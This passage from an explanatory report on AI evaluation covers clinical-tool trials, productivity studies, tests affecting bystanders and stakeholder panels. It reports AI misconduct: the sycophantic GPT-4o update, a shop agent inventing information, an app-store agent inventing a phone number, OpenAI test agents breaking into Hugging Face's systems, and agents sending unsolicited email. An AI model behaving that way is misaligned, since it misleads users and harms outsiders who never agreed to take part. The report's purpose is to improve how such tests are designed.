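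The split also appears within the randomised trial. When the expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). But the researchers found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure, and patients in both arms gave the same median satisfaction score, 4 out of 5. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, compared with 4 cents for running the model, though the researchers added this analysis after the trial and did not count the tool's other costs.

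The earlier study supports a narrower claim than "better care", because its raters saw only the notes and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. Errors in history-taking, which depend heavily on what the clinician writes down, fell the most, by 32%. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but random disagreement tends to hide a difference rather than create one, so the fuller notes are the bigger worry. OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters.

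Besides switching the tool on, Penda appointed colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved, compared with their peers. In the first month, before this campaign, treatment errors fell by only 4% (with an interval from a 3% rise to an 11% fall), which is compatible with no effect. The randomised trial added no such incentives. The earlier study is therefore evidence that the tool and the coaching together reduced errors visible in the notes. The trial measured the benefit to patients directly, but the result was uncertain.

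### When people misjudge their own speed

Asking users whether a tool helped them is even easier. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared such answers with how long the work took. The researchers, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers. The developers brought 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI.

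Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier trial, which estimated that 96 Google engineers were about 21% faster with AI on one assigned task, also with a wide interval. The two trials used different tools, tasks and people, so their results don't contradict each other.

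Both results are now out of date because coding tools have improved greatly, but the finding that developers misjudged their own speed by 39 points remains useful. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial (METR, 2026). Those ten took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

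METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, since some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

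Time saved can overstate the value of an AI tool, even when it is measured accurately. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week might count a week saved, even though the chart was never worth a week's work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of how much the value of their work increased ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

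These are still people's guesses about themselves, from a survey with a very low response rate, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value. METR (2026) also had a model use transcripts of coding sessions to estimate how long the work of seven staff members would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long. The note treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the gain in productivity. A company that wants more useful software should therefore have someone judge the finished work as well as time it.

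### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an error that reached far more people. An update to GPT-4o flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later.

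Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which some users receive a new version and the company compares their responses with those of other users. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new version, which also did well on most of OpenAI's stored tests. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

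The A/B test measured the wrong outcome, so a larger one would not have helped. People may enjoy flattery that is bad for them. The update had also been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured whether the training had achieved its target. A separate measure, such as how often the model endorsed a plainly bad plan, would have been more informative.

OpenAI now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and that it will give more weight to hands-on testing. This seems right, but OpenAI has not said how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. Without that figure, nobody can tell how well testers' doubts predict a bad update. Those doubts could at least prompt a specific test before release.

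### When a simple measure is enough

Consultation time is a sensible outcome for a tool meant to relieve crowded hospitals, though it can be a poor guide to care. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes the specialist a short report. The trial randomised patients at two hospitals in western China to use the chatbot alone, use it with staff help, or not use it. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

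Consultations lasted an average of 4.41 minutes without the chatbot and 3.14 minutes after patients used it without help from staff, a fall of 29%. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each chatbot report, compared with 4 seconds for the control report. With reading time included, the saving was about 24%. Help from staff made no significant difference, so the hospitals could probably run the chatbot without it. These results are strong evidence of a practical benefit for a hospital short of specialists' time.

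The ratings also favoured the chatbot, but they are weaker evidence. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5 with the chatbot and 3.44 without it, but they knew which group they were in. Specialists rated how much the reports helped them coordinate care at 3.69 in the chatbot group and 1.73 in the control group. The control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary of the patient's symptoms would have scored higher.

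A shorter visit is good for patients only if the doctor misses nothing important. Tao and colleagues compared the specialists' notes and found no systematic differences between the groups in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring about the doctors' work, but the trial's main outcomes did not include whether patients recovered.

### Evidence from primary care

Two systematic reviews from October 2026 suggest that trials of AI in primary care seldom measure whether patients' health improves. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found ten studies of AI tools used by clinicians on real patients. Some tools helped find disease. In one trial, software that reads heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter to patients,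 such as symptoms or physical function. Neither showed a benefit, and one measure of function favoured usual care.

In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), Naye, Ouellet and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 11 studies. Workflow improved more consistently than health did, especially in structured tasks such as screening and referral. Only two studies had specified safety outcomes in advance, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the system or overrode it.

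The reviews share several studies, so they aren't independent confirmations. In both, the reviewers judged much of the research to be at high risk of bias, and the searches ended too early to include Penda's randomised trial. The reviews also don't establish whether AI fails to improve patients' health or whether researchers have rarely run trials that could detect an improvement. The review by Jain and colleagues included only two trials of patient outcomes, so the shortage of trials is a large part of the explanation.

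### A rule for choosing

The primary outcome should be the result closest to the tool's purpose that meets three conditions: the tool could plausibly change it, it happens often enough for the trial to detect a worthwhile change, and someone can judge it independently of the tool and its users. If the researchers can afford to measure only a proxy, they should look for earlier evidence that improving the proxy improves the real result, and limit their claims to the proxy.

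For the outpatient clinics, treatment failure would be the outcome closest to the tool's purpose, but they may not have enough patients to detect a difference. They could instead measure treatment errors, as judged by a second physician who examines a random sample of patients without knowing which clinicians had the tool. This costs more than reviewing notes, but it avoids mistaking better notes for better care. A good result would support the claim that the tool reduced errors, but not that it made patients healthier. Patients may prioritize other outcomes, which is one reason to involve them in the choice.

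Secondary outcomes should track the steps between the tool and the patient: whether clinicians saw the warning, whether they changed the plan, whether the change was right and whether the patient recovered. These outcomes help explain a disappointing result. In Nigeria, health workers followed 34% of the recommendations, and a model classified only 58% of those they followed as bringing the plan closer to the physician's. Getting health workers to follow more of the advice would therefore not have been enough, because much of it pointed away from the physician's plan.

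The clinics should also list possible harms before the trial, including needless tests, missed referrals, and correct prescriptions that clinicians change because of a wrong warning. For the most important harms, they should decide how large an increase they would tolerate and recruit enough patients to rule out a larger one. Staff also need a way to report problems that nobody listed, and a named person should have the authority to pause the trial.

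A tool can work well on average but fail one group of patients, so the clinics should choose a few subgroups in advance, such as children or patients who speak another language, and directly compare the tool's effects between groups. In the trial by Tao and colleagues, high-income patients and those in children's departments did not report significantly more attentive doctors with the chatbot. But the children's departments had only 86 patients in the two main groups, which may have been too few to detect an effect.

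Detecting a difference in effect between two equal-sized subgroups takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size, because each subgroup has half the patients and the comparison combines the uncertainty of both. Few trials are that large, so the clinics should usually treat an apparent difference as a reason for further testing. If it suggests serious harm to children, they should switch the tool off for children in the meantime.

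## How are systems tested where bystanders are exposed?

The researchers in Kenya could ask patients for consent before including them in the trial, but a company testing a driverless car can't ask everyone who crosses the road in front of it. These people are *bystanders*, who are exposed to the system without using it or choosing to take part. Because they can't refuse, they depend on limits to the test, someone who can stop it, and reports of what went wrong. California's road-testing rules include all three. Police trials of facial recognition and tests of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by using other software) have relied much more on the testers' own judgement.

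### Three stages on the road

In California, a company must test its self-driving cars with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), sets a minimum of 50,000 miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The DMV's earlier *Order to Adopt* required the safety driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take control.

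The company must also submit a *safety case*, a document that uses evidence to argue that the car is safe enough. It must address at least 14 topics, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington. Before the DMV permits a commercial service, it must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. To change any of seven things, such as the days its cars operate, a company needs a modified permit, which requires more mileage and paperwork.

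Public authorities can still intervene when a car has no safety driver. The DMV can restrict the number of cars, where they drive, how fast, and in what weather. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Police have no driver to ticket, but since July 2026 they have been able to send the company a notice of a traffic violation. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

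According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies report each collision within five days (an older rule allowed ten), then send updates and a monthly summary. During testing, they also submit monthly figures on miles driven and hard braking. They report system failures if there is a safety driver, and cars that got stuck if there isn't. In commercial service, companies stop reporting hard braking and submit the other routine figures quarterly. The DMV therefore receives fewer early warnings when the most bystanders are exposed, although a large fleet also drives enough miles for its crash reports to become informative.

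### Why rare crashes need so many miles

Driving the 50,000-mile minimum can expose frequent faults, but it shows little about how often a car crashes. According to the robotaxi company Waymo, US drivers are involved in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average human driver would have an 85% chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash, compared with 72% for a car that crashed twice as often.

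Deaths are far rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If the death rate is F per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, this probability must be no more than 5%:

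n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F

The US rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 272 million miles, more than 5,000 times California's minimum for a testing stage. A single death would raise the required distance to about 430 million miles.

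Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it falls below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate within 20% of the true rate would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate of the time, that meant 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving day and night for 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. A safer car would need more miles to reach the same number of deaths. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and that developers would need other methods and regulators would need adaptable rules.

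Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This distance isn't directly comparable to the RAND figure, though the two are almost equal. RAND used a national average for all roads and vehicles and assumed no deaths during the test, while Waymo's figures cover city streets, where the human death rate may be different. Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it considers the distance still too short for a significant result.

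The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes on city streets, to June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
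| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Rear-end collision with an injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The rows for pedestrians and cyclists matter most to bystanders. The figure for serious crashes is based on only three crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even the lower end would be a large benefit.

Waymo chose the method and nobody randomised the cars, so the comparison could be biased. The figures for human drivers include drunk drivers, and they are adjusted for location but not for time of day. The count of human injury crashes also relies on an estimate that 32% go unreported. These problems could change the size of the benefit, but they would have to be very large to explain a drop of four-fifths. Crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, which is a useful check because that comparison makes no adjustment for unreported crashes.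 Outsiders can repeat the calculation, since Waymo publishes its mileage and federal regulators publish the crash reports.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. It covers every company that reports to the federal regulator and doesn't need mileage data, but without that data it can't show which cars crash more often.

### A ban without a collision

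A good record in one setting is weak evidence of how a system will perform in another. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' warnings that the data cover only urban roads mapped beforehand.

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from all the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that three of the cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction, and that the DMV found such incursions kept happening despite earlier corrective measures. In another incident, a car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-site incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other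 markets. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the ban was the second halt to Waymo's California freeway service that year.

The DMV was right not to wait for a crash. Road workers are few, so collisions with them would hardly affect a rate calculated over hundreds of millions of miles, yet a car that drives into a work zone could kill several at once. The order also shows the value of a permit that a regulator can narrow. The DMV probably found it easier to act early because it could remove one type of road and leave the city service running, rather than having to close the whole service or do nothing.

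But the restriction covers testing as well as paid rides, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*. Waymo will therefore need evidence from simulations, closed tracks or other states to show that it has solved the problem, and none of these can fully reproduce the roads where the fault appeared.

### Faces in the crowd

Live facial recognition scans far more bystanders than people the police are looking for. Cameras capture everyone who passes, software compares each face with a police watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop anyone it flags. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of the technology between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of them and published an independent report in 2019.

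Only 8 of the 42 alerts assessed in the report proved correct. Officers dismissed 16 alerts as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist. The Met objected to the report's tone and preferred to measure false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which was about one in 1,000.

False alerts can be reported as a share of everyone scanned or as a share of all alerts, and both figures can be correct. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera, five of them are on the watchlist, and the system flags four of the five and ten other people. The false alerts amount to 0.1% of the crowd but 71% of all alerts. Passers-by need the first figure to judge their risk of a mistaken stop, and officers need the second to judge how likely an alert is to be wrong. A police force should publish both, along with the number of watchlisted people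 the system missed.

When South Wales Police used facial recognition at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the system's 2,470 alerts were wrong. The force blamed this partly on poor images supplied by other organisations. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of the technology unlawful, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased.

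Fussey and Murray mainly criticized the design of the London trials. The Met called them trials, but it used real watchlists and arrested people, so the public faced an active police operation. The research plan focused on whether the software worked, and much less on whether the police needed it or how it affected the people scanned. Passers-by had little chance to give meaningful consent, and officers could treat someone who avoided the cameras as suspicious. These flaws are serious because more accurate software would not have corrected any of them.

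Later technical tests addressed part of the criticism. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software used by the Met and South Wales Police. It sent volunteers past the cameras, so it knew whom the system should recognise. At the police's usual setting, the system recognised 89% of them. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, about one passer-by in 6,000 would trigger a false alert. The laboratory found no significant racial difference at this setting, but at more sensitive settings black people were more likely to trigger a false alert.

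False alerts have since become rare, but it is still unclear whether they disproportionately affect black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and ten people wrongly flagged, eight of whom were black. The Met stressed that no false alert had led to an arrest, but six of the ten people were stopped. Ten cases are too few to measure a disparity precisely. But even if half of the passers-by had been black, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance only about once in 18 times. To measure any disparity properly, researchers would need to know the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras.

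Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reported that Sussex Police called facial recognition "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts in three months. Even with no errors in 61 alerts, the true share of false alerts could be almost 5%.

The Met has shifted its focus from the accuracy of the alerts to claims about crime. From October 2025 to March 2026 it tried fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London. IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests* reports that the Met mounted them at two places on one shopping street and switched them on only when officers were there. This limited where and when bystanders were scanned, and meant officers could check an alert at once.

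The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests and a 10.5% fall in local crime compared with the same period a year earlier. The arrests show that the cameras help officers find wanted people. The fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because the Met did not compare the area with a similar one without cameras. If the rate in the title refers to time when the cameras were on, they ran for only about 100 hours, or 2% of the six-month pilot. Arresting frequent offenders could still reduce crime at other times, but extra patrols or a citywide decline in crime could also explain the fall.

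A better trial would send officers to several similar shopping streets and randomly choose which days the cameras were on at each. This would show how many more wanted people the officers found because of the software. To measure the effect on crime, the Met would have to randomise whole areas for longer periods, since an arrest on Monday can prevent a theft on Friday. Neither design needs more cameras than the Met already plans to use. The Met is expanding its use of the technology despite a legal challenge, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*.

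### Agents with money and customers

An AI agent can affect strangers just by emailing them or selling them something. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an increasingly common type of test in which researchers give an agent one long, realistic task, often on live websites, and then read the records of what it did. Researchers may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a puzzle that blocks automated visitors.

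In the best-known example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs put a Claude-based agent in charge of a small automated store in Anthropic's office in June 2025. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost a substantial amount of money because it planned poorly, invented information and gave excessive discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and more locations, the shop made a weekly profit, but journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* still persuaded the agent to give away stock.

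The office was a sensible place to start because the customers worked for the company running the test, and that company bore the losses. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a street-front shop and asked it to hire staff. A bad decision there could leave someone out of work, so the low stakes of the office shop don't justify this test.

In the first experiment of CRUX, a project to run such evaluations regularly, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had an isolated computer and its own accounts, and the researchers checked on it daily. They rehearsed the process twice without submitting anything, to avoid taking up Apple's reviewers' time. A person had to approve the app's public release.

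The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The researchers intervened five times, but only once because of an error by the agent, which lost track of where its login details were. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

The records also showed that the agent invented a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, although it had asked for help with its login details. The number was in a range reserved for fiction, so no stranger could have received a call, but nobody had planned that protection. The researchers suspect that their instructions contributed, because they had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. A score that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app would not have shown that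 the agent invented a number or that the app's sound switch did nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which ability they are testing, record every human intervention, publish the agent's records, monitor it in real time, rehearse first, and report the cost. They concede that such tests are hard to repeat, can't rank models reliably, and may show only what an agent can do at its best. The app test supports their warning that app stores should prepare for automated submissions, but it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 3%.

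Most of these recommendations protect the quality of the evidence. Rehearsal and live monitoring also protect outsiders, but none of the six covers identifying the people an agent might affect or limiting how many it can reach. In AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Publishing complete records may create a new problem if the records include messages from people who never agreed to take part.

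### When a closed test acquires bystanders

Tests designed to be isolated may still need precautions for bystanders, because isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to be part of the test. OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated, so a plan that listed only the intended participants would not have identified any bystanders.

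Testers should therefore list the people a capable agent is meant to reach and the people it could reach if the barriers failed. The second list determines how much monitoring the test needs, even when its designers consider a failure unlikely. Testers can also use it to identify whom to contact if something goes wrong.

OpenAI let in outside investigators. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at the company. METR published the report on August 26, about seven weeks after the incident began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for more thorough access in such cases, including complete records, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and reproduce their behaviour. Companies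 and investigators should agree on these terms before a test, since a company under pressure after an incident has more reason to restrict access.

### Stopping a test in time

| Test | Limits on exposure | Who can stop it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in California | Stages, minimum mileage, permitted roads and conditions | Safety driver, company or DMV | Crash reports and, for Waymo, mileage |
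| Fixed cameras in Croydon | Two places on one street, only when officers are present | The police | Arrests and crime figures from the Met |
| CRUX app test | One app, isolated computer, human approval for release | The researchers, or Apple by rejecting the app | Actions, interventions and costs |

A person who can stop a test protects bystanders only if that person can act before the system causes harm. A safety driver has only seconds to do so. In the app test, the agent finished in 45 minutes, so daily checks were far too slow to catch a bad submission, and the safeguard was human approval before release. Limiting an agent's actions can also give people more time to step in. A cap of 20 emails a day, for example, would stop an agent that can send 100 an hour from sending 2,400 between daily checks.

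It also matters who can stop a trial. The DMV doesn't profit from Waymo's rides and can overrule the company. The Met runs the cameras, chooses where to put them and publishes the results, so it has a reason to continue a trial that an outsider might end. The CRUX researchers were also judging their own test, but others can use the published records to question their decisions. A police force can't publish its watchlist, but it could let independent researchers inspect the alerts and give someone outside the force the authority to suspend a trial.

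Reports should include failures that harmed nobody. The cars in the construction zone hit no one and the invented phone number reached no one, so a rule that covered only injuries would have missed both. Reports should also state how many miles, faces or messages the test involved, because ten false alerts in a crowd of a thousand is a much higher error rate than ten in a crowd of a million.

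## Who should take part in testing?

A test is more likely to expose a fault if someone taking part can notice it. A system's *stakeholders* are the people who use it, run it or pay for it, and anyone else it affects. No project can recruit all of them, so planners have to work out what each group would notice that the others would miss.

### What each group can notice

Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes how the company tested the PeopleLens, smart glasses for children born blind. The glasses recognise people nearby and use directional sound to tell the wearer who and where they are. They combine a model that locates people with one that recognises faces. The face recognition model had scored above 90% in earlier tests, but the two models together recognised only 10% of the people in a realistic dataset, where people did not always face the camera.

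The *intended users* showed which errors mattered. If the glasses were pointing at someone's chest, a sound signalled this, and the child could look up and hear the name, so failing to name someone was a minor problem. But the glasses also named people who had already left, which confused the wearers, so Microsoft focused on that error. Both errors would have counted equally in a single accuracy score.

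*Domain experts*, in this case parents and teachers, used a tool that replayed the camera images beside the system's output under different settings, and they spotted patterns of odd behaviour. A blind child may not know that the glasses have failed to detect someone standing silently in the room, but a sighted teacher can see it. Microsoft doesn't say what the patterns were, so it is hard to tell how much the experts improved the glasses.

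Experts are less reliable when they imitate users. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, with 41 that physicians had invented. Colloquial expressions appeared in 59% of the real messages but only 20% of the invented ones, and the physicians overused abbreviations. Two-thirds of the invented messages described a dangerous problem, compared with 8% of the real ones. The physicians were more useful as judges. Three of them read every real message and decided whether it described a danger, which patients often can't tell.

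*Front-line staff* know whether a tool fits into the working day and how people work around it. The nurses in Thailand, for example, discouraged patients from having their eyes photographed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company. The company's leaders had pushed for it partly to show that they were doing something with AI, and the team did not adequately consult the staff it was meant to help. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the company never deployed it.

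Staff often don't see what happens after they have used a tool. Kim and colleagues also studied a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. A staff member there wanted concrete information about the tool's effects but had no way to get it. Some effects are visible only to the *people affected* by a tool who never use it themselves. In Amsterdam, these were people applying for social assistance. The city had built Smart Check, a model that selected applications for investigators to examine. In late 2021, the city presented the model to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups.

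According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that the model used the applicant's year of birth, which it considered discriminatory. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities. The developers removed some variables, though the council had advised them to stop altogether. An accuracy test could not have revealed the objection about personal data, which concerned whether the tool was worth having at all. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) cites a similar case in child welfare, where parents helped researchers understand the shortcomings of a predictive algorithm.

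The *organisation that will run the system* has records that nobody else has. Amsterdam first tried Smart Check on recent applications without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city adjusted the training data and most of this difference disappeared. The city's records from a live pilot in 2023 then showed new biases. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

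An organisation can do this only if it controls its own records. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software developer for its data and failed to give state auditors complete and timely figures.

*Independent evaluators* can challenge the organisation's conclusions. According to the city, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the results and found that the pilot had mostly led to more investigations, with almost no improvement in the chance that an investigation was justified. It is hard to say who is right because Smart Check completely replaced the old method during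 the pilot, leaving no comparison group.

### Choosing participants for a benefits tool

Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, select stakeholders by four criteria taken from earlier research. *Harm* is how badly the project could damage a group's interests. *Urgency* is how soon the project must deal with the group's claims. *Legitimacy* means that even those whose behaviour the group influences would accept its influence as justified. *Power* is the ability to impose its will on others. A group that meets two or more criteria counts as an important stakeholder. For a tool like Smart Check, the ratings might look like this:

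| Group | Harm | Urgency | Legitimacy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit applicants | High | High | High | Low |
| Partners and children living with them | High | Low | Unclear | Low |
| Advice workers who help applicants | Low | High | High | Low |
| Investigators | Low | Low | High | High |
| Welfare department | Low | Low | High | High |
| Outside software supplier | Low | Low | Low | High |

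Jauhar and colleagues admit that such ratings are subjective and that the project's managers usually decide who counts. A more serious flaw is that, on these ratings, the two-criteria rule would leave out children who live with an applicant, even though investigators can ask for the applicant's bank statements and visit the home. A better rule would include any group that faces serious harm, whatever its other ratings.

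The other criteria can then settle practical questions. Urgency determines whom to consult first, here applicants and their advisers, before the model selects any live cases. Legitimacy helps to choose representatives, such as an advice centre that works with current applicants. Power identifies who must attend for the findings to change anything, but powerful groups rarely need help to be included. The city's panel would consist of recent applicants (including some whom investigators had examined and cleared), members of their households, advice workers, investigators and a manager who can change the tool.

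Other people can't reliably speak for the applicants. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people not on benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded accurate guesses. *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (Zowghi and da Rimini, 2023) also warns developers not to treat diverse members of their own team as substitutes for the groups a system affects.

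The choice of participants can also influence what the test measures. Lighthouse Reports compared how the original Smart Check model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
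| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second. Someone who had filled in the form correctly might care more about the third, and an investigator who wanted to avoid pointless visits might prefer the fourth. If the true rate of problems differs between groups, an imperfect model generally can't be equal on every measure, so better statistics won't determine which one to equalise. Applicants should help make that choice before the pilot begins.

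### How many people from each group?

Suppose 300 randomly chosen people each try a system once and none of them has a serious failure. Rearranging the formula that gave 272 million miles for driverless cars shows the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of no failures among n people:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system fails none of 300 testers, its true failure rate is probably below 1%. But if a minority makes up 5% of the testers, that is only 15 people, and the same calculation shows only that the failure rate for that minority is probably below 18%. A system that failed one in ten members of this minority would still have a 21% chance of failing none of those 15.

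Recruiting more of the minority than its share of the population helps a great deal and costs the majority little:

| How the 300 testers are chosen | Minority testers | Other testers | Limit for the minority | Limit for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the population | 15 | 285 | 18% | 1.0% |
| With extra minority testers | 59 | 241 | 5% | 1.2% |
| In equal numbers | 150 | 150 | 2% | 2% |

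If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a proportional sample would need 1,180 testers to include 59 from the minority. A sample of 300 that includes 59 overrepresents the minority, so if any testers encounter failures, the researchers must weight the results to estimate the rate for the whole population. For example, 6 failures among the 59 minority testers and 2 among the other 241 give an unweighted rate of 8 in 300, or 2.7%. Weighting the two groups' rates by their population shares of 5% and 95% gives 1.3%.

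Small groups are an even bigger problem when only some cases can reveal a failure. The 2,000 messages in the study by Basu and colleagues came from 1,679 patients, of whom 19 were American Indian or Alaska Native. If these 19 patients sent dangerous messages at the same rate as everyone else, they sent about two. A tool that caught both could still miss up to 78% of dangerous messages from this group.

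These limits assume that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit for the 15 minority testers doubles to 36%. A project can't recruit extra people from every small group, so it should prioritize groups that face the worst harm or that it has reason to expect will get different results, such as people who speak another language. In Amsterdam, reducing bias by nationality widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. A panel chosen only by nationality might have had too few parents to reveal the change.

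### Volunteers, paid panels and enthusiasts

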